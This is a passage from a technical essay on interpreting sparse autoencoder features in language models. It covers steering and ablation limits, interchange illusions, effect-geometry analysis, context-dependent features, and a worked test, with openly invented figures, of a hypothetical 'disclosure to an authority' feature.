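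The averaging is meant to separate what a direction generally disposes the model to say from how the model uses it in one prompt. It can therefore hide effects that vary between contexts. Because $t'$ can come after $t$, the lens also covers words the model might write much later. When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply, the lens showed words such as "halfway", "done" and "thoughts" while the model simply counted. "Halfway" and "done" appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer.

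The lens can also guide an interchange intervention. Each token has a direction in a layer, so researchers can measure the activation vector's components along two tokens' directions, swap them, and leave the rest of the vector unchanged. If the model then behaves as though one word had replaced the other in its reasoning, the directions were contributing to its behavior rather than merely correlating with it.

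For the disclosure feature, the lens might list "admitted", "authorities" and "penalty". An analyst would still have to decide what these have in common, because the basic lens works with single tokens and no token means "disclosure to an authority". The lens would also be unhelpful for a feature in roughly the first third of the layers, where its lists are mostly noise.

### Limits of intervention

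Steering usually takes a feature outside the range it has in ordinary text, and Templeton and colleagues typically had to do this to get interesting effects. When they set the Golden Gate Bridge feature to ten times its maximum activity, Claude began to identify itself as the bridge. It doesn't do this when it reads an ordinary article about San Francisco, so the effect is poor evidence of what the feature does at normal strength. Their explanation is that related features are usually active together, so one of them has to be unusually strong to make up for the absence of the rest. That may well be right, but it would mean that steering tests the feature in a situation that never occurred in training.

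Some methods reduce the problem. Gur-Arieh and colleagues chose strengths that changed the next-token probabilities by equal amounts for different features, which makes comparisons between features fairer. Dupre la Tour and Mossing compared their results with the effects of random features. Ablation usually makes a smaller change than steering at many times the maximum, and the Jacobian lens describes the effects of only tiny changes. If strengthening a feature suggests that it means disclosure, but ablating it during a confession has no effect on "penance", the steering result deserves less weight.

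Interchange interventions can mislead in a different way, by activating a pathway that the model was not using. Makelov and colleagues show how this can happen with two directions at right angles. One is disconnected: it differs between texts A and B, but nothing later in the model reads it. The other is dormant: it would change the output if it were active, but it has the same value on both texts. Suppose the activation vector is $(1, 0)$ on text A and $(-1, 0)$ on text B, where the first number is for the disconnected direction and the second for the dormant one. A researcher carries out the exchange along the diagonal between them:

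$$\mathbf{v} = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt{2}}(1, 1)$$

The projections onto $\mathbf{v}$ are $1/\sqrt{2}$ for A and $-1/\sqrt{2}$ for B, so the difference is $\sqrt{2}$. Adding $\sqrt{2}\,\mathbf{v} = (1, 1)$ to B's vector gives $(0, 1)$. The component along the dormant direction was 0 on both texts and is now 1, so the output changes as if the researcher had found the variable, even though the model never used $\mathbf{v}$ to carry it.

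Makelov and colleagues found such a direction in GPT-2 small, in a task where the model has to supply the right one of two names. The direction seemed to encode the names' positions, although it was in a part of the model that contributes almost nothing to the task. They also found a direction that passed their other checks, this one in the running total between layers, where they consider exchanges less prone to the illusion.

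Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that even good explanations can count as illusions under this definition. They attribute the examples from real models to the way Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. Whoever is right about those examples, a researcher can check a particular direction by removing the part that later computation doesn't use. In the calculation above, that leaves $(0, 1)$. Both texts have a projection of 0 along this direction, so exchanging their projections has no effect. A direction that really carried the variable would keep its effect. SAE features should be less vulnerable to this illusion than directions that researchers find by searching for a large effect on the output, because an entry for a direction along which activations hardly vary does little to help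 an SAE reconstruct them.

Changing a feature can also affect other concepts even when the feature tracks only one. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) generated sentences from a grammar that controlled voice, tense, sentiment and subject area. Most SAE features tracked at most one of these concepts, though each concept was spread over many features. The researchers then set the most relevant feature for each concept to five times its maximum and used classifiers on the model's last layer to see what changed. Selectivity, the intended change divided by the total of the unwanted changes, averaged around 0.3 for most of their SAEs, so the unwanted changes together were more than three times the intended one.

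The features barely interacted, so steering two at once had almost exactly the sum of their separate effects. Suppose that raising a tense feature changes the score for past tense by 2 and the score for positive sentiment by 0.5, while raising a sentiment feature changes those scores by 0 and 2. Raising both changes them by 2 and 2.5. The effects add exactly, but the tense feature still can't be used to change tense alone. Mueller and colleagues studied only four concepts, artificial sentences and two small models, so unintended effects on other concepts may be smaller or larger elsewhere. Still, when the texts that activate a feature all share one concept, an analyst can't conclude that steering the feature will affect only that concept. Nor do mixed effects show that a feature represents several concepts.

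Mixed effects raise a version of the disjunction problem. If a feature meant whatever it causes, the "provocative" feature would mean "incendiary rhetoric, or bad advice, or undue agreement", and no effect could be a mistake. The distance problem also returns, because the feature changes the next layer, which changes the scores of tokens, which change the text, which changes GPT-5's grade, and any of these effects could be what the feature is for. Steering alone can't show which one it is, just as it couldn't settle the "exposure" case.

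Consumer-based theories answer that what a feature represents depends only on the effects that led training to keep it. Ablation can provide some evidence of which effects those are. A researcher would ablate the disclosure feature on ordinary text like the training data and record the loss on each later word. If the loss rises on "fine" after a customs declaration and on "penance" after a confession, the feature helps the model predict both words. If the loss falls on words of flattery or alarm, the feature's effects on those words are probably side effects that training didn't remove.

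Researchers can then look for a common route to these effects, as they would for a feature's causes. Suppose the disclosure feature makes "fine" and "penance" more likely through a later feature for consequences. Holding that later feature at its normal value should remove both effects, and researchers would replace the list of effects with the shorter description "leads the model to predict consequences." If each effect has its own route, the list may better describe what the feature does, even if every text that activates it is about disclosure.

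## Whether a feature does the same work in every context

A feature that makes "fine" more likely on a customs form and "penance" more likely after a confession may be doing the same work in both contexts or different work in each. Researchers can investigate this by removing the feature in many contexts, recording how every output score changes each time, and comparing the changes. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of this method called Feature-Effect Geometry Analysis (FEGA). Each list of changes is a point in a space with one dimension for every token in the vocabulary, and FEGA classifies the shape of the cloud that a feature's points form across contexts.

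### Measuring agreement between effects

For each context $c$, the researchers take the SAE's reconstruction of the activation vector, $\hat{\mathbf{x}}^{(c)}$, and run the rest of the model on it to get a list of output scores, $\phi^{(c)}(\hat{\mathbf{x}}^{(c)})$. They then set feature $j$ to zero, which gives the reconstruction $\hat{\mathbf{x}}^{(c)}_{-j}$, and run the model again. The removal effect is the difference:

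$$\Delta_j^{(c)} = \phi^{(c)}\big(\hat{\mathbf{x}}^{(c)}_{-j}\big) - \phi^{(c)}\big(\hat{\mathbf{x}}^{(c)}\big)$$

Both runs start from a reconstruction, so the SAE's error can't be mistaken for an effect of the feature. A negative entry means the feature had been raising that token's score, since the score fell when the feature was absent.

Removing a feature always changes the vector at the SAE's layer in the same direction, and only the size of the change varies. But later layers process this change together with everything else in the vector, so the same change can affect the output differently in different contexts.

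To compare directions, the researchers divide each removal effect by its length, which gives a vector $\mathbf{v}_i$ of length 1 for each of the $n$ contexts. The mean directional agreement is the average product over all pairs of different contexts:

$$C_j = \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i \neq k} \mathbf{v}_i \cdot \mathbf{v}_k$$

It is 1 if every removal changes the scores in the same direction, about 0 if the directions are unrelated, and negative if they tend to oppose each other. Here is an invented example with a vocabulary of only two tokens:

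| Context | Change in "fine" | Change in "penance" | Direction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First customs form | −2 | 0 | (−1, 0) |
| Second customs form | −1 | 0 | (−1, 0) |
| First confession | 0 | −3 | (0, −1) |
| Second confession | 0 | −1 | (0, −1) |

The product is 1 for the pair of customs forms and for the pair of confessions, and 0 for the other four pairs, so the agreement is $2/6 \approx 0.33$. If the researcher had instead added the two scores together to get one score for words about consequences, all four changes would have been negative and the agreement would have been 1. Measuring effects token by token can therefore make a consistent abstract effect look inconsistent.

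FEGA requires at least eight contexts in which the feature has a measurable effect. It classifies a feature as having a single direction if the agreement is at least 0.80 and the cloud of effects is nearly one-dimensional. Otherwise, it checks whether the effects point in opposite directions along one line, form several tight clusters, lie in a space of a few dimensions, or vary around their average in only a few dimensions. A cloud that passes none of these tests may get a looser label, such as "diffuse". If no looser label fits, FEGA classifies the geometry as undefined.

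### Features for facts and features for operations

Hoang and colleagues asked whether the shape of the cloud depends on the kind of job a feature does. They borrow two terms from programming, where a variable can hold a value or a pointer, the address where a value is stored. A value-like feature is tied to fixed information, such as the fact that Paris is in France, while a pointer-like feature is tied to an operation, such as copying, that acts on whatever is in the prompt.

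They studied Google's Gemma 2 2B, using three SAEs trained on the same layer, each with about 65,000 features. One was a ReLU SAE and one a Top-k SAE. The third was a Matryoshka SAE, which has to reconstruct activations with smaller portions of its dictionary as well as the whole. There were five tasks:

| Task | What the model has to do | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Literal Sequence Copying | Find an earlier occurrence of a random sequence of words and give the word that came next | "attorney impair georgia all berry" is followed by "enlarged", as it was before |
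| Word Content | Spot trigger words among distractors and give the label that the prompt assigned to them | "produce" and "smell" together call for "find" |
| PrOntoQA | Complete a rule about invented categories | Every storpist is a "stopin" |
| Token Translation | Translate a word, following examples in the prompt | "apple" becomes "Apfel" |
| RAVEL | Recall which country a city is in | Paris is in "France" |

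The first three tasks are pointer-like, since the prompt determines the answer. RAVEL is value-like. Translation is a mix of both, because the prompt sets the target language but the model must already have learned the word.

For each of the first four tasks, the researchers collected 50,000 prompts that the model answered correctly, grouped into 1,000 families, each with a common template, set of examples or rule. They kept a feature if it was active at the last token in at least 90% of all prompts, and in at least 90% of the prompts within at least 90% of the families. This left between 4 and 78 features for each task and SAE. Some features recurred across tasks; with the Top-k SAE, for instance, 40% of the features selected for either copying or Word Content were selected for both.

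They selected the value-like features differently, by searching for a small set that could transfer a fact between prompts. Exchanging these features between a prompt about Tokyo and one about Paris should make the model place Paris in Japan, without changing what it says about the language or continent. The search selected 12,900 features from the ReLU SAE, about a fifth of its dictionary, so some of them may have little to do with countries. It selected 2,828 from the Top-k SAE and 3,654 from the Matryoshka SAE. For each SAE, the two methods selected no features in common.

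A feature can be active throughout a task without helping with it, so the researchers removed all the features selected for a task at once and measured the model's accuracy. For comparison, they removed 20 random sets of the same size, matched for how often and how strongly their features were active. In all 12 combinations of task and SAE, removing the selected set lowered accuracy more than removing a random set did on average. Removing nine Top-k features cut accuracy on Word Content from 100% to 18.4%, while removing random sets left it at 93.6% on average. The effect was smallest on copying with the ReLU SAE, where accuracy fell to 95.7%, compared with 98.3% for the random sets. These tests show that the sets matter, but not that each feature in them does.

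The researchers then classified each feature's cloud of effects. The pointer-like column combines all three SAEs and includes the features selected for translation. It counts a feature once for each task it was selected for.

| Result | Pointer-like | Value-like, ReLU | Value-like, Top-k | Value-like, Matryoshka |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Selected | 239 | 12,900 | 2,828 | 3,654 |
| Too few measurable effects | 0 | 5,185 | 1,661 | 1,904 |
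| Undefined geometry | 159 | 4,760 | 441 | 759 |
| Diffuse | 74 | 1,860 | 277 | 452 |
| Some low-dimensional structure | 3 | 1,078 | 424 | 530 |
| Both ways along one line | 0 | 12 | 0 | 2 |
| Several tight clusters | 0 | 0 | 11 | 1 |
| Single direction | 3 | 5 | 14 | 6 |

Of the 80 pointer-like selections with a defined geometry, 74 were diffuse and only 3 had a single direction. Value-like features had low-dimensional structure much more often, in 14% to 36% of the cases with enough measurable effects. But only 25 of 10,632 (about 0.2%) had a single direction, compared with about 1% of the pointer-like selections. Hoang and colleagues suggest that removing even a feature for France might have varied effects, making "Japan" more likely in one prompt and shifting the model towards "Spanish" in another.

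The results come from one layer of one small model, and from highly structured prompts. The researchers used at most 64 contexts per feature, and they warn against applying their conclusions to the many features without a defined geometry. They measured effects only on the final scores, so they may have missed cases where a feature has a simple effect a layer or two later that the rest of the model then spreads over many tokens.

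### What scattered effects can and can't show

A diffuse cloud doesn't necessarily mean that a feature stands for many things. The same copying operation should raise the score of "apple" when it copies "apple" and the score of "car" when it copies "car". The selection method also made varied effects likely, since a feature had to be active on nearly every prompt, whatever the answer. Grouping the prompts by answer would be more informative. If the effects agree closely when the answer is "car", and again when it is "apple", but not across the two groups, then the feature is probably helping with the copying. If they don't agree even when the answer is the same, the scatter needs another explanation.

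The rest of the model may make up for the missing feature, as it can in other ablations. *Many Are My Names* (2026) points out that other features may carry the same information and that the model may recover it from other tokens. The effect that remains after this compensation could differ between contexts for reasons unrelated to what the feature represents.

Features that are each active on a single token make a useful comparison because we know which output to check. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied such features in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* Deleting a feature lowered the model's score for its token in 178 of the 208 layer conditions they tested. But in one family of SAEs, the token stayed within a factor of two of its original rank at least 96% of the time. So the same kind of feature can look important or dispensable depending on the SAE.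 Even when deleting a feature reliably affects its own token, the effects on other tokens' scores may differ between contexts.

We should expect an SAE feature's effects to vary somewhat between contexts, even if it stands for a single concept. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) looked separately in eight neutral contexts for the direction in activation space that most promotes words for a given concept. Directions for the same concept kept only 10% to 40% of their alignment when moved to another context. An SAE feature has just one direction, so it can't match the best direction for its concept in every context.

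A low agreement score can also hide a substantial common effect. Suppose that each removal effect has a shared part of length $s$ and a part specific to the context of length $r$, and that all of these parts are at right angles. The product of two effects is then $s^2$, and each has a squared length of $s^2 + r^2$, so the agreement is

$$C = \frac{s^2}{s^2 + r^2}.$$

If the shared part and the specific part are equally long, the agreement is 0.5. To reach 0.80, the shared part has to be at least twice as long as the specific part. So the disclosure feature could support "authorities" in every context and still not count as having a single direction, if it supported "fine" or "penance" just as strongly where each is appropriate.

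*Do You CARE to Generalize?* (2026) splits a concept's direction inside a model into a part common to several environments and, for each environment, a remainder at right angles to that part. An analyst could look for the shared part of the disclosure feature's effects in a similar way, by averaging the normalised effects across contexts and listing the tokens that change most. If these are words such as "authorities" and "investigate", and the same words appear when the analyst repeats the calculation on new kinds of disclosure, that would support the single-concept reading even though the effects vary between contexts. If the list contains only punctuation, the contexts may share only a style.

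Several tight clusters seem to be better evidence for the disjunctive reading, but Hoang and colleagues say that clusters don't by themselves establish several meanings. FEGA accepts clusters only if each is coherent and accounts for at least a tenth of the cloud, and if the grouping holds when the researchers repeat it on subsets of the contexts. Clusters that meet these criteria could still reflect the task, the prompt's template or the token's position. For example, half of an analyst's customs prompts might end with "the traveller had to pay a" and the other half with "the traveller was". Removing the disclosure feature could lower "fine" in the first half and "fined" in the second, producing two clusters that differ only grammatically.

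The invented customs forms and confessions also form two perfect clusters, and these do match the subject. But "fine" and "penance" are both consequences that an authority imposes, so one concept could explain both. The disjunctive reading would be more convincing if the clusters still matched the subject after the analyst varied the templates, and if no single description covered the feature's effects in both clusters.

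A single direction also does not prove that a feature represents only one thing. For example, a feature active at the end of a sentence and at the end of a line of code might make a new line more likely in both cases. Its effects would be nearly the same in both contexts even if the network had combined two unrelated cues for the same output.

### Features that follow the topic of a text

In the copying tasks, a feature's effects change with the prompt, but its function stays the same. Some other features seem to represent different ideas in different texts. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) call these context-binding features in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*. They found them in SAEs for Gemma 2 2B while studying dense features, which are active on more than a tenth of all tokens.

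Dense features often come in pairs with nearly opposite directions. An SAE feature can't have negative activity, so the dictionary needs two features to cover both directions along a line. For one pair from layer 12, the first feature was active on facts about a casino and the second on the search for a buyer in one text. In another text, the first was active on healthcare and the second on a press conference. A pair from layer 13 separated children's mental health from mentions of a podcast in one text, and promotions at a restaurant chain from financial measures in another.

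The researchers tested such pairs by steering:

1. They gave the model a passage of at least 400 tokens and collected the phrases in it on which each feature had been active for at least five tokens in a row.
2. The model continued the passage three times: without steering, steered towards the first feature, and steered towards the second. For steering, they removed the vector's component along the pair's directions and added the chosen feature at twice its earlier activity in that passage.
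3. A second language model judged whether each continuation was more like the first feature's phrases, more like the second's, or unclear.
4. Whenever steering changed the verdict from the unsteered one, they checked whether it had changed in the intended direction.

Random changes would go in the intended direction about half the time. The layer 13 pair scored 81.5%, and another pair from layer 12 scored 76.5%. The researchers then had the judge compare the continuations with phrases that had activated the same features in other texts. Across the 11 highest-scoring pairs, 2% to 5% of verdicts were unclear when the phrases came from the same text, compared with 53% to 80% when they came from other texts.

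The steering results are good evidence that these directions affect which topic the model pursues. The rise in unclear verdicts is weaker evidence that the features' content changes, because features with fixed but abstract content could produce it too. For example, steering the disclosure feature on a customs form might make the model write about import duty, which a judge who had seen only confessions could easily call unclear. Running the same test on features whose content is well established would show how much of the rise is due to the change of subject.

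Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the features might represent something general that is hard to put into words. When they asked a language model to label one feature using examples from a single text, the labels were specific, such as a particular book series or band. With examples from different texts, the labels became vague, such as "Lists or enumerations of related items or concepts". They note that labels for any feature may fit one text too closely.

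In the layer 12 examples, the first feature was active on a subject (the casino or healthcare) and the second on an event (a search or a press conference). Perhaps the pair separates what a text is about from the events it reports. Two texts are far too few to establish this, but an analyst could test it on new articles. The first feature might also stand for the main subject of the current text, whatever that is, a type of content that the four readings don't include.

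### One rule with varying content

Ordinary language has words that work this way. If Mary and John both say "I am a philosopher", Mary says something about Mary and John says something about John. Yet "I" isn't ambiguous, and neither of them has to learn a new meaning for it. The philosopher David Kaplan (1977), in *Demonstratives*, explains this by distinguishing two kinds of meaning. The character of "I" is the rule that it refers to the speaker or writer. Its content on a particular occasion is the person the rule picks out. Kaplan represents a character as a function from contexts to contents:

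$$\text{character}(\text{context}) = \text{content}$$

For "I", the function gives Mary when Mary is speaking and John when John is. For an expression whose meaning doesn't depend on context, it gives the same content every time.

The distinction explains how two expressions can have the same content on one occasion and different contents on another. Someone who says "today" on Tuesday has to say "yesterday" on Wednesday to refer to the same day. Similarly, a feature for the main subject of the text and a feature for casinos could have the same content throughout an article about a casino. An analyst who had only that article couldn't tell the two features apart, but could do so with an article about healthcare.

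The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Indexicals* contrasts words like "I" and "you" with ambiguous words like "bank". An ambiguous word has a fixed, limited number of meanings, while the single meaning of "you" gives it a virtually unlimited number of contents. Applied to features, this gives three possibilities that make different predictions about new texts:

| Reading | Comparable word | What the feature stands for in a new kind of text |
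| --- | --- | --- |
| Single-concept | "disclosure" | The same thing as before |
| Disjunctive | "bank" | One of the things on its existing list |
| One rule, varying content | "you" | Whatever the rule picks out there |

The third reading could fit any feature unless it is restricted. "Confession in texts about churches, and import paperwork in texts about airports" is also a function from contexts to contents, but it is just a list in another form. Like a general concept, the rule has to be simpler than the list and work in new cases. Features that help with the pointer-like tasks do well by this standard, because the copying task used random words and PrOntoQA used invented ones, so a stored list of answers would not help.

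A feature that follows a general rule can still represent the same thing in every context. One feature supplies one number along one direction, which is far too little to specify which of thousands of words to copy, so the rest of the model has to supply the word. A copying feature might therefore always represent "this sequence has occurred before", and other parts of the model might use that information to find the next word. This explanation is simpler than saying that the feature represents "enlarged" in one prompt and "car" in another, and it fits the same effects.

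The same argument applies to context-binding features, though it is less decisive. A slip of paper with "I" written on it doesn't identify the writer either, but the word still refers to that person. Kaplan adds that the rule for "I" determines its referent in any context, while "that" usually needs something extra, such as a pointing finger. A context-binding feature could work like "that", with the rest of the activation vector supplying the extra information. Whether its content then varies depends partly on the theory of content. On a consumer-based theory, it depends on whether later layers use the feature as a sign of the particular subject, such as the casino, or only as a sign that the text has returned to its main subject.

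Either answer counts against the disjunctive reading, since both give the feature one general role. But the two answers require different labels, and if the feature's content varies, a monitor built on it would need the surrounding text to determine what the feature represents.

The disclosure feature is inactive on most texts, so it is less likely than a dense feature to follow the topic of every text. But it could follow a narrower rule, such as "the person here who can act on this information". It would then stand for the priest in the confessional and the officer at customs. To test this, an analyst could write a scene in which a traveller declares jewellery to a customs officer while a priest waits in the same queue, and stop where the next word could be "officer" or "priest". If removing the feature lowers the probability of "officer" relative to "priest", the feature helps the model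 pick out the person who can act. If removing it makes every consequence of the disclosure less likely but leaves the relative probability of the two words unchanged, the constant content "disclosure to an authority" is the better explanation.

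## A worked test: is this feature about disclosure to an authority?

An analyst who wants a verdict on one particular feature needs criteria for when a unit represents something. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposes three for language models. A pattern of activations represents a property of the input if:

1. Information: the pattern carries information about the property.
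2. Use: the model uses this information to perform a task.
3. Misrepresentation: it is possible, at least in principle, for an activation vector to misrepresent the property on some input.

To test the information criterion, researchers train a probe, a small classifier that receives only the activations, and check whether it predicts the property on new inputs. To test the use criterion, they edit an activation vector so that such probes become less certain about the property while their predictions about other properties stay roughly the same. If the model uses the property, its output should then get worse in a way that fits the property. For example, a model might give "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1% after "the man with the children". If the edit removed information about whether the subject is singular, the two verbs should move towards 50% each. A change to 99% "was" and 1% "were"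 might also make the output worse, but it wouldn't be evidence that the model uses information about singular and plural.

To illustrate misrepresentation, Harding imagines a model that wrongly judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical, perhaps because it takes "waltzes" for a verb. Researchers would edit the vector until the probes classify the word as a noun. If the model then judges the sentence more likely to be grammatical, the original vector had misrepresented the word.

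*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (Freiesleben, 2023) proposes two conditions for a part of a model to represent a concept. The part must be active on instances of the concept, and removing or manipulating it must change the concept's role in the prediction. For example, a part represents addition if it is active whenever the network adds and the network can no longer solve ordinary addition problems without it. Ronge and colleagues adopted these conditions for their study of coffee features.

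Neither proposal settles whether a feature has one content or several. Freiesleben's first condition doesn't require the feature to be inactive on anything, so the feature that was active on 96% of tokens satisfies it for climate change and for almost any other subject. A feature that stood for "confession or customs paperwork" could satisfy both conditions for confession and, separately, for customs paperwork. Harding admits that the three criteria do little to explain what makes content determinate. If two properties are so closely correlated that researchers can't change the information about one without changing the information about the other, Harding accepts that it may be genuinely indeterminate which of them the activations represent. An analyst can sometimes avoid this indeterminacy by writing texts in which only one of the two properties is present.

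### A candidate in Llama 3.1 8B

Feature 28616 in layer 20 of Llama 3.1 8B would make a good subject for such a test. It comes from a JumpReLU SAE with 32,768 features and has a page on Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features. OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini labelled it "references to complaints, whistleblowing, or reporting incidents to authorities". The feature is active on 0.303% of tokens, which would be about 9,500 tokens in the page's sample of 24,576 passages of 128 tokens each.

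Of the ten tokens that the page lists as most directly promoted by the feature, eight are forms of "report" or "reporting", with scores of up to 0.44, and the other two are "complaint" and "complaints". The tokens it most suppresses have much weaker scores, between −0.13 and −0.15. They include "guilt", but also fragments such as "elocity", so we can infer little from them.

All three main readings fit this page. "Reporting to authorities" suggests a single concept, the full label lists three things, and the promoted tokens would suit a feature that only tracks the word "report". The surface reading deserves particular attention because the "coff" and "mor" features that Ronge and colleagues found belong to the same family of SAEs. But the promoted tokens aren't decisive evidence for it. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) points out that a feature can also change which tokens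 its own position attends to, or make later tokens attend more to that position, without matching any recognisable token.

### Eight kinds of scene and some new ones

The test below would suit feature 28616, but the results that follow are invented and describe the disclosure feature of the running example. To make predictions, the readings have to be more specific:

- Single-concept: somebody gives information to a person or body with the standing to act on it.
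- Disjunctive: somebody owns up to a wrong, or somebody supplies details for an official record. This covers all five original contexts, because the penitent and the pupil own up, while the traveller, the patient and the engineer supply details.
- Surface: the text contains a form of the word "report".

In ordinary text, disclosures, authorities and the word "report" tend to occur together. Freiesleben describes a similar problem with images. If basketballs are the only orange things in a dataset, a direction that researchers find for basketballs may really be a direction for orange. The remedy is to make every combination of speech act, listener and wording occur equally often. The table gives one example of each combination, followed by three new kinds of disclosure.

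| Scene | Single-concept | Disjunctive | Surface |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| On the phone to the regulator, the engineer reported a crack. | Active | Active | Active |
| On the phone to the regulator, the engineer mentioned a crack. | Active | Active | Inactive |
| On the phone to a friend, the engineer reported a crack. | Inactive | Inactive | Active |
| On the phone to a friend, the engineer mentioned a crack. | Inactive | Inactive | Inactive |
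| On the phone to the regulator, the engineer asked for the weather report. | Inactive | Inactive | Active |
| On the phone to the regulator, the engineer asked for the forecast. | Inactive | Inactive | Inactive |
| On the phone to a friend, the engineer asked for the weather report. | Inactive | Inactive | Active |
| On the phone to a friend, the engineer asked for the forecast. | Inactive | Inactive | Inactive |
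| Talking to her coach, the athlete said that a stranger had offered her a banned drug. | Active | Inactive | Inactive |
| Talking to the judge, the juror said that a man had followed her home. | Active | Inactive | Inactive |
| Talking to the Keeper of the Wells, the villager said that the rope was fraying. | Active | Inactive | Inactive |

The single-concept and disjunctive readings predict the same results for the first eight scenes, so only the new kinds of scene can distinguish them. The athlete has done nothing wrong and isn't filling in a record, but her coach can act on what she says. The Keeper of the Wells is an invented office, so the network can't have a stored entry for it.

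The listener comes first in every scene because a language model processes each token using only the text before it. In "The engineer reported a crack to the regulator", the feature's activity at "reported" couldn't depend on the regulator. The analyst would write perhaps 50 versions of each scene, varying the people and subjects, and record the feature's highest value after the comma, measured before the SAE applies its threshold. The analyst has to leave out the marker at the start of the text. Ronge and colleagues found two features in the same layer as feature 28616 that reached activities of 156 and 100.5 on that marker, though their labels were about money and weight loss.

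Recent work on reasoning shows how often the wording factor can overturn a label. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) took as candidates the features whose activity differed most between texts with and without step-by-step reasoning. They then inserted a few of each feature's most activating tokens into texts without reasoning. Across 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, this activated between 45% and 90% of the candidates. For the rest, a language model wrote texts without reasoning that activated the feature, and paraphrases of reasoning that didn't. No candidate met all of their criteria for a genuine reasoning feature. Choosing features by comparing two styles of text may favour word detectors, so the proportion of word detectors could be lower among features found in other ways.

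Ma and colleagues also explain why an SAE might prefer the words to the concept. In their simplified model, the activation vector for a piece of reasoning is

$$\mathbf{h} = a\,\mathbf{v}_1 + b\,\mathbf{g}.$$

Here $\mathbf{v}_1$ is the direction of a recurring cue, such as the word "wait", and $\mathbf{g}$ is a random vector, spread over many other directions, that represents the variation in reasoning. If the dictionary's directions are at right angles, a sparsity penalty of weight $\lambda$ shrinks the vector's component along each direction by $\lambda/2$ and sets anything smaller than that to zero. Suppose that $a = b = 1$, that $\mathbf{g}$ covers 100 directions, and that $\lambda = 0.6$. The cue keeps 0.7 of its strength. The other components are typically about 0.1, and all but about one in 370 fall below the cut-off of 0.3 and become zero. Disclosures also vary greatly, while the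 word "report" stays the same. Because the model leaves out how an SAE learns its dictionary, it gives a reason to test whether the feature tracks the word, but not to assume that it does.

### Invented results for the scenes

Suppose the feature's threshold is still 2.0 and the inputs for each kind of scene follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.4. The averages are invented, and the shares follow from them.

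| Speech act and listener | Average input with "report" | Average input without | Share active with "report" | Share active without |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Disclosure to an authority | 3.0 | 2.7 | 99% | 96% |
| Disclosure to a peer | 1.6 | 1.3 | 16% | 4% |
| Question to an authority | 1.5 | 1.2 | 11% | 2% |
| Question to a peer | 1.3 | 1.0 | 4% | 1% |

The word "report" adds 0.3 to the input in every row, but that is rarely enough to activate the feature. Changing a question into a disclosure adds 1.5 when the listener is an authority and only 0.3 when the listener is a peer, so the feature responds mainly to the combination of disclosure and authority. If the change had added 1.5 for both listeners, a better label would have been just "disclosure".

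These results satisfy Harding's information criterion. The amount of information that the feature's activity carries about a property $Z$ is

$$I(Z; A) = H(Z) - H(Z \mid A),$$

where $A$ is whether the feature is active, $H(Z)$ is the uncertainty about $Z$ beforehand, and $H(Z \mid A)$ is the average uncertainty that remains once we know $A$. A quarter of the scenes are disclosures to an authority, which gives an initial uncertainty of 0.81 bits. Knowing whether the feature is active removes 0.58 of them. But it also provides 0.20 bits about whether the listener is an authority, whatever the engineer says. The feature carries information about both properties, so this criterion can't choose between them.

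Suppose the analyst tests the new kinds with 60 scenes about athletes, jurors, villagers and others, none of which contains "report". The feature is active on 52 of them, but on only 3 of 60 matching scenes in which the same people ask the same listeners an ordinary question. The disjunctive reading predicted that the feature would be inactive in both groups, so the analyst should reject that reading in its current form. Adding athletes and jurors to the list would not explain why the feature also responds to the Keeper of the Wells.

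### Swapping and removing the feature

A feature could pass all of these tests and still make no difference to what the model does next. The analyst therefore intervenes on confession and customs texts and measures how the model's expectations change. Each measure compares the probabilities of two continuations:

- Consequences: the listener does something about the information, or changes the subject.
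- Duty: the speaker had to say it, or was free not to.
- Penalty: a penalty that suits the setting ("penance" or "fine"), or an unrelated word from the same setting ("candle" or "ticket").

In the earlier figures, the feature's activity was 1.1 on the confession and 0.4 on the customs form. Ablation sets both values to 0, and the swap exchanges them. The invented results are changes in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities. A change of −0.9 would turn an even chance into about 29%.

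| Intervention | Change in activity | Consequences | Duty | Penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ablate on the confession | −1.1 | −0.9 | −0.5 | −0.7 |
| Ablate on the customs form | −0.4 | −0.3 | −0.2 | −0.3 |
| Give the customs form the confession's value | +0.7 | +0.6 | +0.3 | +0.4 |
| Give the confession the customs form's value | −0.7 | −0.6 | −0.3 | −0.4 |

Ablation has larger effects on the confession, but it also changes the feature's activity more there. In all four rows, each unit of activity changes the expectation of consequences by about 0.8, and the other two columns are about as consistent. The feature therefore seems to have the same function in both settings.

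The swap tests whether the feature represents customs paperwork at low activity and confession at high activity, a possibility that ablation would miss. If it does, giving the customs form the confession's value should make "penance" a more likely output in the customs context. Suppose the analyst finds that the probability of "penance" hardly changes, while "fine" becomes more likely. The higher value then means more of the same thing, perhaps a clearer or more serious disclosure.

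Harding's objection to swaps is that researchers who copy an activation vector from text A to text B assume that the model represented A correctly and that the two texts match in every other respect. Exchanging the value of a single feature reduces the influence of other differences between the texts, because the rest of the vector stays the same. Using the average value over 50 confessions, instead of the value from one, reduces the effect of any single text the model represented incorrectly. Harding also suggests comparing an edit with random edits of the same size. If moving the vector by 0.7 in random directions changed the expectation of a penalty by 0.4 at least half the time, the table would be very weak evidence about this feature.

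These results indicate that the feature represents disclosure to an authority. The eight kinds of scene count against the surface reading, the new kinds count against the disjunctive reading, and the interventions show that the network uses the feature the same way in two very different settings. A list of every possible kind of disclosure would fit the scenes equally well, but it wouldn't explain why kinds new to the network have the same effect as familiar ones.

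### Active everywhere, used only in some contexts

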